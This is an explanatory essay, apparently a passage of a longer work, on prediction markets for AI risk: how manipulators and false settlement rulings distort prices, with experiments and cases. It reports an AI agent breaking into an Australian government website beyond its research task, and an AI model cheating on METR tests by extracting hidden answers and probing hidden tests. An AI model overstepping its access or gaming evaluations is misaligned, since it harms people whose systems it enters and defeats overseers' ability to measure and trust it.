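A reputation for manipulation may hurt a developer that cares about its losses as well as the price, because traders who expect it to lie won't believe it when its good news is true. Chen and colleagues analyse this problem in an LMSR market where Alice trades first and Bob second. Alice also receives an outside payment that depends on the final price, and Bob knows this. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control uses a market's forecast to decide how many flu vaccines to buy, and a vaccine manufacturer trades in that market.

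Suppose the developer's tests have given either reassuring evidence, which means the chance of an incident is 2%, or worrying evidence, which means it is 8%. Each is equally likely, so the market opens at 5%. Bob has no evidence of his own and will move the price to whatever he infers from the developer's trade. With b = $10,000, a developer with worrying evidence that moves the price to 2% loses $528 on average compared with honest trading. If it gains more than $528 from a final price of 2% instead of 8%, it will lie whenever Bob would believe it, so honest trading can't be an equilibrium.

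There may still be an equilibrium in which Bob learns the truth. Suppose the gain is $1,000. A developer with reassuring evidence can push the price below 2%, to just under 1%. A developer with worrying evidence would lose about $1,000 on average by doing the same, so it has no reason to. Bob can therefore conclude that the evidence is reassuring and move the price back up to 2%. The push costs the developer with reassuring evidence only about $41 on average, because it thinks the risk is lower. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get degrees that less able workers would find too costly to be worth getting.

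The method becomes absurd when the gain is large. With b = $10,000, a developer that gains $10 million from a lower price has to stake about $125 million before Bob can safely believe it. An honest developer would expect to lose about $2.5 million of that, and the price would be practically zero until Bob trades. The model assumes that everyone can afford such bets.

Chen and colleagues prove that full revelation is always possible when Alice's and Bob's evidence is independent. It can be impossible when their evidence is related, because a developer with bad news may then have more to gain from being believed than one with good news. Even where full revelation is possible, other equilibria can exist in which Alice makes the same trade whatever she knows, so Bob learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues argue that the informative equilibria are more plausible under certain conditions, but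 the theory can't determine which equilibrium real traders would settle on.

All of this assumes that Bob knows about Alice's outside interest. If he knows only that she might have one, and that interest is large enough, information is always lost. In the example, an evaluator with reassuring evidence and no outside interest would move the price to 2%. A developer with worrying evidence can make the same trade to be mistaken for the evaluator, whenever the developer gains more than $528 by doing so. With $10 million at stake, b would have to be about $189 million to prevent this.

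One proposed remedy is to pay the manipulator enough to cancel his interest in the price. Huang and Shoham note that the sponsor would have to know how large that interest is and be able to afford the payment. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) still described resistance to manipulation as an important open question.

Making traders declare their interests would be cheaper. In Huang and Shoham's model, an honest trader who knows who the manipulator is can ignore him. In Chen and colleagues' model, Bob may be able to tell when Alice is honest if he knows what she stands to gain. A public register of positions held by AI companies and their staff would give other traders some of that knowledge, but it would drive away well-informed employees who don't want their employers to see their bets.

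## What happened when people tried to manipulate prices

The argument that manipulation is expensive depends on other traders noticing a false price and having the money and confidence to correct it. Researchers have tested this by paying people to distort prices in laboratories, placing random bets in real markets, and studying suspected attacks on election markets. Most of the older studies found that prices recovered quickly, but in the largest field experiment, the effect of the bets was still detectable 60 days later.

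Only one of these experiments used a market scoring rule, and it tested bluffing rather than manipulation for an outside benefit. In the others, people traded with each other, bet into a common pool, or traded on Manifold under its constant-product rule.

### Manipulators who bore their own losses

In an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006, people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Each half of the traders knew a different amount that it would not pay, so together they had enough information to work out the answer. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that Hanson's team concluded the manipulation didn't work because the other traders knew its direction and allowed for it. Hanson and Oprea's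 model predicts this result when everyone knows what a manipulator wants.

An AI developer would care less about the price itself than about what legislators conclude from it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added observers to a market. The observers had no information except the prices and had to say whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulators shared a target value, chosen without regard to the truth, and earned more when more observers predicted it. They tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

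As Deck and colleagues point out, an observer who was 51% sure would give the same answer as one who was 99% sure. This matters for a rare risk, because a legislator who puts the chance of a billion-dollar incident at 5% and one who puts it at 1% would both answer No, but they might vote differently on a safety law.

The manipulators in both experiments also had weak incentives. They all benefited if the manipulation succeeded, but each paid for his own trading losses, so each would have preferred to leave the expensive trades to the others. A single company with $10 million at stake doesn't have this problem.

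### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues gave their manipulators much stronger incentives. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of laboratory money and a signal that was right two-thirds of the time about whether an event was "Black" or "White". They traded shares worth 100 if the event was Black, by posting and accepting offers for three minutes. In 16 of the 20 rounds they faced a manipulator, who knew the event's color and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. His pay depended only on how much a group of forecasters, who watched the market without trading, staked on the wrong event.

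The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight signals was 0.69 in a session without manipulators and 0.59 in another where traders had 50% more money, so extra money alone did little harm. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. The bets of forecasters new to the experiment had a correlation of −0.51 with the true event, so these forecasters would have done better to ignore the market.

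The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money in those rounds. Knowing the true event probably helped the manipulators, because they could profit from other people's mistakes on some trades and mislead onlookers with others. A developer that has tested its own model might have a similar advantage.

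The ordinary traders lacked the money and the confidence to correct the price, because each had a quarter of the manipulator's money and a signal that was wrong a third of the time. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran only one session of each kind, so all the manipulated prices came from one group of eight ordinary traders. The experiment shows that a manipulator can destroy the information in a price, but not how often this would happen.

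The manipulators left traces. Rounds with a manipulator averaged 26 trades, compared with 16 in rounds without one, and prices stayed closer to 50. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks, so the unfilled offers still contained information. The most successful forecasters watched whether bids outnumbered asks and mostly ignored prices. Forecasters watching an LMSR market could not do this, because it has no unfilled offers. They would have only the price and the record of trades.

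### When people stop trusting the price

Besides distorting prices, a manipulator can make people distrust the market. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested whether people still use a market's information when they suspect manipulation. They ran 196 markets in 14 sessions. In each market, eight people traded shares in three possible states of the world, only one of which was true. Four traders could rule out one of the false states, and the other four could rule out the other. Four managers then saw the transaction prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100.

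In some markets, two of the traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for a state that the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the ordinary traders and managers knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| Manipulators in the market? | Highest price was on the true state | Votes for the right policy | Votes for the policy manipulators wanted |
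|---|---|---|---|
| No, and everyone knew | 93% | 88% | 4% |
| No, but the others weren't sure | 95% | 71% | 7% |
| Yes, and everyone knew | 75% | 53% | 26% |
| Yes, but the others weren't sure | 68% | 47% | 21% |

(For markets without manipulators, the last column counts votes for the policy that the same two traders would have wanted if they had been manipulators.)

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices were as informative as in the first row, and a manager who always voted for the state with the highest price would have earned an average of 374 units. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

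When manipulators were present, the managers did even worse. Following the highest price would still have earned them more than the 100 units from the status quo, but their actual votes were worth less than 100. When they knew that manipulators were present, they voted against the market 30% of the time. A large gap between the top two prices was a simple sign that the market could be trusted. The highest price was at least four times the next highest in 28 of the manipulated markets, and it was on the true state in 25 of them.

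This suggests that a developer might be able to defeat a safety law without moving the price, because rumours of manipulation might be enough to make legislators ignore a well-founded warning from the market. However, the managers were students making quick decisions, and they couldn't investigate a suspicious trade as a legislator's staff could. Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade and telling decision-makers about the restriction, which could increase trust as well as reduce manipulation.

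### Bluffing under a market scoring rule

The experiment with a market scoring rule, *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012), tested the theory that traders will bluff, or delay revealing what they know, to earn more within the market.

When traders took turns in a fixed order, those with complementary information (like Alice and Bob with their two coins) delayed more than others, and the price took longer to reflect what they knew. The theory predicted both results, but it also predicted that these traders would bluff more, and they didn't. When people could trade at any time, as they can in most real markets, the theory's predictions failed.

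The fixed order also produced more accurate prices, so a sponsor with a small panel of evaluators might do better to have them trade in turn, although this would be awkward on a question that stays open for years. Jian and Sami found no significant difference between reporting probabilities and trading shares. The two are mathematically equivalent, but people may not use them equally well, so the result is useful to a sponsor choosing how to present the market.

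The experiment doesn't show how hard it would be for a developer to hold the price of a catastrophe at 1%. Testing that would require paying traders for a false price in a market run by a scoring rule, which none of the studies discussed here did.

### Racetracks and elections

At a racetrack with pool betting, the winners share the money staked on the race, so the odds depend on how much people have bet on each horse. The economist Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

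This was reassuring at the time because it suggested that other gamblers didn't follow his money. It is weak evidence that traders step in to correct manipulated prices, because cancelling a bet removes it from the pool, so the odds would have returned to normal even if nobody had bet against him.

Election markets provide evidence over longer periods. Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical presidential betting markets*, found that betting on American presidential elections between 1868 and 1940 gave remarkably good forecasts despite attempts to manipulate the odds. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied alleged and actual attacks on election markets on Wall Street, at the Iowa Electronic Market and on the exchange TradeSports. They also made 15 bets in two related Iowa markets during the 2000 presidential election. In a later version of the paper,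 they concluded that almost every attack moved prices at first, but that prices soon returned close to their previous levels.

In 1999, a political party in Berlin asked its supporters to push up its price in a market on the state election. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel found that this moved the price only briefly.

The effect of such attacks is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. The motive can be unclear too. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines an apparent attempt at manipulation by a large trader, using a record of every transaction over two years in Intrade's market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election. But a record of trades doesn't show why someone made them. A rich partisan who keeps buying shares in his candidate may want to make the campaign look healthy, or he may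 think his candidate will win.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided both problems by making the suspicious trades themselves and choosing each market's treatment at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned each of 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold to one of three groups with equal probability. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

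The two groups of pushed markets started about 10 points apart. If other traders had fully corrected the pushes, the average gap would have returned to zero.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the push that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders did push the prices back, but mostly in the first week. The 60-day estimate is less precise than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero. Without the 46 markets that had already resolved by then, the gap is 5.9 points.

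Each push cost at most $2. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a five-point push would have cost more than 200 units of Mana, Manifold's own currency, and users could turn 100 Mana into a $1 donation to charity. Nobody could earn much by correcting a push, either. Larger sums might attract more correction, though users also cared about their public rankings, and Manifold's prices were about as accurate as those of real-money exchanges.

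In a follow-up experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down by four points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. This cost an average of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell substantially from its initial 8 points, but the markets pushed up still had higher average prices on every day measured. Manifold suspended most of these markets in February 2025, so only the first six days of data cover the whole sample.

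Prices seemed to recover faster in the dollar markets than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and the dollar markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the day before the push, about 43% of the push disappeared in the dollar markets and 51% in the Mana markets. So there is no sign that the chance to win dollars made much difference by itself.

### Which markets resisted

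Rasooly and Rozzi also compared how quickly different kinds of market recovered in the main experiment. One comparison used Metaculus, where people submit probability forecasts instead of betting, because traders can check a suspicious price against a Metaculus forecast. The table shows how much of the push disappeared within a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
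|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| At least the median total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

The differences all go in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these features at random, so some other difference between the markets might explain these results. For example, a question that is also on Metaculus may be better written.

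Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the price change caused by manipulation remained after a week.

To explain why recovery was incomplete, Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market that used the constant-product rule and had 11 cautious traders with fixed beliefs. After a push from 50% to 55%, the price recovered only about 40% of the way, because the traders had limited money and wouldn't take large enough positions to undo the push completely. Adding traders brought the price closer to its old level. The price recovered less when traders learned from it, and not at all when they fully adopted it as their own belief.

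The first of these effects would also occur in an LMSR market. Suppose the manipulator pushes once and keeps his shares, and the other traders have a combined risk tolerance of T and don't change their beliefs. By the earlier rule for cautious traders, the fraction of the push that remains, measured in log odds, is

b/(b + T).

If b is $10,000 and ten traders each have a tolerance of $2,000, a third of the push remains. If a developer pushed the billion-dollar question from 5% to 1%, the price would recover only to about 2.9%. If the sponsor raised b to $100,000 without attracting more traders, the push would cost ten times as much, but the price would recover only to about 1.3%. A sponsor that increases b therefore also needs to attract more money from honest traders.

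### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from how precisely each study could measure a lasting effect. Even with 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi's 30-day estimate had a standard error of 0.9 points. If prices in Iowa fluctuated as much as those on Manifold, an estimate from 15 independent bets would have had a standard error of five or six points, almost as large as the effect Rasooly and Rozzi found. Rhode and Strumpf could easily have missed a lasting effect of that size.

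The size of the price change probably also matters. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that prices still looked plausible after a five-point change, whereas a much larger one might have attracted attention. This is a guess, because they didn't vary the size, but it would help explain why prices recovered after conspicuous attacks on election markets. It wouldn't explain the result of Deck and colleagues, whose manipulators had enough money to keep trading until the round ended. Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated each market only once, and they think a manipulator who made repeated bets of different sizes could do better.

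Having more traders makes correction more likely, but a market with hundreds of accounts may still depend on a few rich traders to correct its prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites recent research showing that a small group of traders on large online platforms accounts for most of the holdings and profits, and that bots and professionals do much of the trading. In the simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), concentrated wealth and noisy information can together keep prices distorted.

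Outside information gives traders the confidence to correct a manipulated price. Racegoers see many similar races, so they may broadly agree on what the odds should be, and modern election bettors have polls. But a published probability can't be essential, because the old Wall Street election markets resisted manipulation before scientific polling existed. Those markets were large and often well organised, which may have made up for the lack of polls.

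Time to resolution matters because a corrector has to wait for his profit. A race is over in minutes and an election has a fixed date, but a trader who corrects a question about 2040 may tie up his money for more than a decade. Rasooly and Rozzi acknowledge that very long questions may be relatively easy to manipulate, but they excluded any that would resolve after 2025, because such questions are less typical of other platforms. (A short wait brings its own danger, since people can also manipulate the price or index that settles a bet, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes.)

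Many AI questions would have few traders, little outside information and a long wait before they resolve, so they probably resemble the markets that recovered slowly. Rasooly and Rozzi's sample did include many questions about AI, but they excluded markets where a push would cost too much, which removed many with prices near 0% or 100%. Their results are therefore little evidence of how quickly traders would correct the price of a very unlikely catastrophe.

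The lack of outside information is the easiest of these weaknesses for a sponsor to fix. The sponsor could pay a separate group of forecasters to estimate the same probability without seeing the market, and publish their estimate next to the price. If the price of the billion-dollar question suddenly fell to 1% while the forecasters' estimate stayed at 5%, traders would have reason to suspect manipulation and legislators would have a second estimate to consult.

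## Settling positions against recorded outcomes

An LMSR market pays traders according to someone's ruling on what happened. Its price therefore estimates the chance of a Yes ruling, which may differ from the chance of the event. Let p be the chance of the event, d the chance that a real event leads to a Yes ruling, and f the chance of a Yes ruling when nothing happened. A Yes share is then worth

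p·d + (1 − p)·f.

If the true chance of a billion-dollar incident is 5%, but only 60% of such incidents would reach the record in time, the share is worth 3 cents plus whatever false Yes rulings add. For a very rare risk, false Yes rulings matter more than missed incidents. Suppose the true chance is 1%, the record never misses an incident, and the chance of a false Yes is 2%. The share is then worth about 3 cents, so honest, well-informed traders would set a price about three times the real risk.

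### From wording to payment

Settlement starts before anyone trades, when the sponsor writes the question, names the source that will be used to resolve it and sets a cut-off. Later, someone collects the evidence and proposes an answer, others can dispute it, and then the venue pays out.

Small gaps in a market's wording can decide a bet. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Polymarket dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes counted as a suit. In another dispute, the company Strategy sold some Bitcoin before a market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and traders sued Polymarket over its ruling of "No". The rules should have specified whether the sale or the disclosure had to meet the deadline.

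On Polymarket, for example, a proposer posts a bond, typically $750, behind an answer, and anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond to challenge it. If nobody challenges it within a set period, the answer stands. A first challenge usually resets the question and calls for a new proposal. A further challenge can send the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. The challenge period lasts between two hours and two days, and a vote takes two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Once the answer is final, Polymarket records what each share pays, and holders can redeem their shares for money.

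Nechepurenko counts 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, a rate of about 1%. He also counts 1,549 clarifications that market creators made to their own rules. Of the clarifications he could match to a request for an answer, about five in six came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification could therefore change the terms of shares a trader already held.

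Many disputes are about timing. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 decisions by UMA voters were "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. A sponsor can prevent most of these disputes by refusing proposals before a stated date.

### A breach that nobody reported for months

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened both public and non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

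Suppose traders had bet on whether an AI agent would gain unauthorised access to a government computer system by 30 June 2026. The table shows when different people learned the answer. It is based mainly on documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in order.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent retrieves the files |
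| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website was vulnerable |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of correspondence |

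A market settled on public records at the end of June would have paid the No side, although the breach had already happened. A more diligent resolver could hardly have done better, because the government's systems had not detected the intrusion and OpenAI found it only in a later review of billions of agent runs. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Albanese's complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributes the gap between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". That may well be true, but a company that wanted a No ruling could secure one by investigating until the cut-off had passed.

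Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June, while the later timeline gives 19 June. Both are right, because it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco when the breach happened. A question that closed at midnight on 18 June would have needed to specify a time zone.

The question's wording would have mattered too, because traders could have argued for either answer to whether an AI agent would "hack Medicare". According to the headlines, an agent had done so, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised". The agent had broken into a separate statistics website, where it accessed aggregate statistics, internal file names, and parts of the site's program files and settings.

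The public account also changed after the announcement. Albanese first warned that the agent might have affected three other government websites. Marles then said its activity there appeared "entirely normal". The documents released in November showed that it had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The best answer to a question about how many government websites the agent had tried to break into would have been different at each stage.

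### One model, three measurements

Like an incident, a test score can be hard to settle on, even though a laboratory runs the test and publishes the result. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same data (METR, 2026).

METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others its submissions included code designed to reveal hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

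| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

A market on whether METR would report a time horizon of at least 24 hours would resolve No in the first case and Yes in the other two. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that specified that method could have been resolved. But METR says it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so the rules would also need to specify how the market resolves when the source publishes a number it doesn't consider reliable.

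The developer has some control over this kind of record. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including a version without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. If a missing measurement counted as No, a developer could get a No by refusing to let anyone test its model.

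### Late, revised and missing records

A sponsor can deal with reporting lags by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the record. For example, the event might have to happen by 30 June and appear in the record by 31 December. The venue can pay the Yes side as soon as the record is clear, but must wait until the second deadline to pay the No side. In the Medicare case, a reporting period of three months after 30 June would have been just long enough. A damage total could take years, since insurers and courts have to work it out.

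Trading should usually stop at the event deadline, even though the record stays open. If it continued, the market maker would still be quoting the old price when the news broke. At b = $10,000 and a price of 5%, the first person to read a prime minister's announcement could take nearly $30,000 from the sponsor for information that everyone else would have minutes later. But after trading stops, the price can no longer reflect evidence that arrives during the reporting period, and traders must wait longer for their money.

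When a source revises its data, the market needs a rule about which version counts. Using the first published figure settles bets sooner but includes early mistakes. The figure that stands on a fixed later date is usually more accurate, but waiting for it gives people more time to pressure the source. For AI incidents, the later figure seems better, because first reports are often wrong about what a system did. The resolver should save a copy of the source page on that date, and later corrections should not reopen the bet.

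A question with no usable answer should be void, and the rules should list the reasons, such as the source closing, changing its method, or declaring its own result unreliable. Naming a backup source makes a void less likely. The payout on a void question also matters. On Polymarket, an "unknown" result pays 50 cents on every share, whether Yes or No. UMA voters reached that kind of verdict in 68 of the 3,323 decisions that Liu and colleagues collected.

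In an LMSR market on a rare risk, paying 50 cents per share on an "unknown" result would reward anyone who could make the question ambiguous. With b = $10,000, a trader who foresaw that result could buy 29,444 Yes shares for $6,419, moving the price from 5 cents to 50. The shares would pay $14,722, for a profit of about $8,300. Paying everyone at the last traded price would be even worse, because a trader could push the price up and then collect at that price.

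Cancelling every trade avoids both problems. Everyone gets their money back, including the sponsor, but anyone who had already sold shares at a profit must return that profit, so the venue has to hold trading profits until settlement. Cancellation still helps people who were about to lose, which gives them a reason to argue that a question is void. A precise list of the grounds for voiding a question makes that harder to argue.

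The sponsor could also use the conditional bets described earlier to let people bet on whether an incident occurs, given that the named source publishes a valid result. If the source doesn't, those bets are refunded automatically. The market separately prices the chance that the source won't publish a valid result.

### Which records exist

Public databases of AI incidents are the most obvious source of recorded outcomes. Editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from press reports, and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to gather incidents from news articles. Both depend on journalists learning of an incident, so neither could have listed the Medicare breach through its usual methods until late September. More press coverage of AI may also raise the number of recorded incidents even if AI systems behave no worse.

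Laws that require companies to report incidents could provide a more complete record, but the reports go to officials. California's frontier AI law of 2025, as passed, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. It exempts individual reports from public-records requests but provides for anonymised annual summaries. It defines these incidents largely in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. New York's RAISE Act, passed the same year, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, also without guaranteeing publication.

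A market can settle on such a report only if somebody publishes it. An annual summary could settle a question about the number of incidents in a year, but anonymised figures can't show whether a particular company was involved. Legislators amend these laws, so a sponsor should copy the current definition into the question instead of just citing the law.

None of these records is enough to settle the billion-dollar question, which requires both a damage figure and a finding that an AI system caused the damage. The sponsor would have to name a second source, such as a loss estimate from a particular insurer or a government inquiry, and say what happens if the two disagree.

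### The prize for a false Yes

Someone who can arrange a false Yes ruling will buy Yes shares first. By the earlier formula, if he raises the price from p to r and the ruling is Yes, his profit is b·ln(r/p). As r approaches 1, the profit approaches

b·ln(1/p).

If nobody else trades, the sponsor pays the whole prize. With b = $10,000 and an opening price of 5%, the prize is $29,957, which is also the most the sponsor can lose. The trader can collect most of it without pushing the price near 100%.

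| Price at which he stops buying | His stake | His profit from a false Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,719 | $13,863 |
| 50% | $6,419 | $23,026 |
| 90% | $22,513 | $28,904 |
| 99% | $45,539 | $29,857 |

If he is unsure that a bribe will work, he buys fewer shares. With an even chance of success, he maximises his expected profit by stopping when the price reaches 50%, where he can expect to make about $8,300 before paying the bribe. If he cares only about his average winnings in the market, he would not try to corrupt a record when doing so costs much more than that.

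A false Yes ruling pays more when the price is low. Suppose the deadline is close, no incident has happened, and honest traders have moved the price down to 0.1%. A false Yes is then worth up to $69,078. The sponsor still pays no more than $29,957, and the people who correctly bet on No lose the other $39,120. Stopping trading well before anyone rules on the outcome reduces this danger, but it doesn't help against someone who planned the fraud earlier.

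A false No is worth much less inside the market, at most $513 from an opening price of 5%. But an AI developer that wanted to hide an incident would care more about lawsuits and new laws than about its bet, so the market profit is a poor measure of its motives.

Raising b makes the price more expensive to manipulate, but it also increases the reward for corrupting the record. In the earlier example, b had to be about $242 million to make one uncorrected push from 5% to 1% unprofitable for a developer with $10 million at stake. With b that large, a false Yes would be worth up to $725 million. At an opening price of 5%, a single b can deter both attacks only if corrupting the record costs at least about 73 times what the false price is worth to the price manipulator. Few incident databases would be that expensive to corrupt, so the sponsor has to protect the record by other means.

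### Threats, and trades in the last ten seconds

People have already targeted records that settle bets. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million in a Polymarket market on Iranian strikes, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Fabian's report was therefore evidence against the position of people who had bet that no strike would count.

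According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), bettors first asked the journalist Fabian to correct his report, then circulated a faked screenshot in which he seemed to agree. One man offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Another threatened Fabian's life and said the report would cost him and others $900,000. Fabian had never agreed to settle anyone's bet. Settling a market on an incident database that relies on news reports exposes journalists to the same pressure, and naming a small evaluation group as the source would expose its members.

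Manipulators can also trade in whatever produces the settling number. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies a Polymarket contract, launched on 12 February 2026, that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract settled on a price feed that averaged several exchanges at a single moment. Someone who held Yes shares could buy Bitcoin just before that moment and push the price over the line. (The event is defined by the recorded price, so this trade changes the event and its record together.)

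After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even as at other times. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the buyers weren't acting on news about Bitcoin.

The authors classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 of them, as manipulated. In normal windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when last-second trading pushed against it. The authors identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which together made $8.2 million in these windows in about two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts are only suspects, because the authors identified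 them by their profits and couldn't observe their motives.

A longer contract and an averaged settlement price both seem to have reduced manipulation. In a similar contract that lasted 15 minutes, last-second order flow rose by only about 7%. In August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, with the averaging period soon set at 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual last-second trading then largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the accounts were chosen for their earlier profits and some of those profits were probably luck, so the disappearance of the last-second trading is better evidence.

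A sponsor of AI questions can apply the same idea by settling each market on more than one reading. A market on a test score could use the median of several runs on different days, with new tasks each time. A market on a register entry could require the entry to stay in place for 90 days.

### Who should resolve the question

Kalshi's own staff check each outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Liu and colleagues consider this approach reliable but labour-intensive for a venue with thousands of markets. A sponsor with ten AI questions avoids that problem but has a conflict of interest. If traders have moved the price from 5% to 60%, the sponsor is $33,499 better off after a No ruling than after a Yes ruling. It should therefore appoint an independent operator whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

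A vote by people who have put up money, such as UMA's, avoids relying on one operator. But when the vote is final, whoever controls it decides the outcome. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed Yes before any qualifying agreement existed, somebody else challenged it, and the voters accepted Yes anyway.

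Liu and colleagues propose adding a second layer. Voters would put up a stake that they lose if a later review finds that they voted for a false answer. Suppose they commit a total of W dollars, and an attacker needs a fraction α of the votes to win. He then has to risk αW, so an attack that could earn him π is unprofitable if

W ≥ π/α.

With UMA's 65% threshold, voters would need to stake at least $46,088 against a prize of $29,957, plus more to cover what other traders might lose. A stake that backs several markets at once has to cover them all together, or an attacker could corrupt every market and lose the stake only once.

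Liu and colleagues tested the condition on past disputed Polymarket questions, using the money outstanding in each as the possible gain. For 24 of the 3,029 questions, meeting the condition would have required more stake than all UMA voters had. UMA also has no independent review that could punish a dishonest majority, so the other questions too relied on something besides this condition, such as voters' fear that a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens.

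The proposal needs voters who are willing to check the answers. In simulations, a reward of $480 or less was enough for 99% of the questions that had sufficient stake, even when checking cost a voter $4 on average, or about 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour. Services Australia's security staff took days to confirm the Medicare vulnerability, even with access to the system that outsiders would not have, so an AI incident question would need better-paid reviewers.

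The security proof also assumes that a correct answer exists, that public evidence reveals it, and that the reviewers always catch and punish a false vote. The review doesn't reverse the original payments, so the person who bought the false Yes would keep his winnings, although victims would receive compensation from the dishonest voters' stakes. A sponsor that can wait should hold all payments until the review period ends, since the delay matters little on a question that has already run for years.

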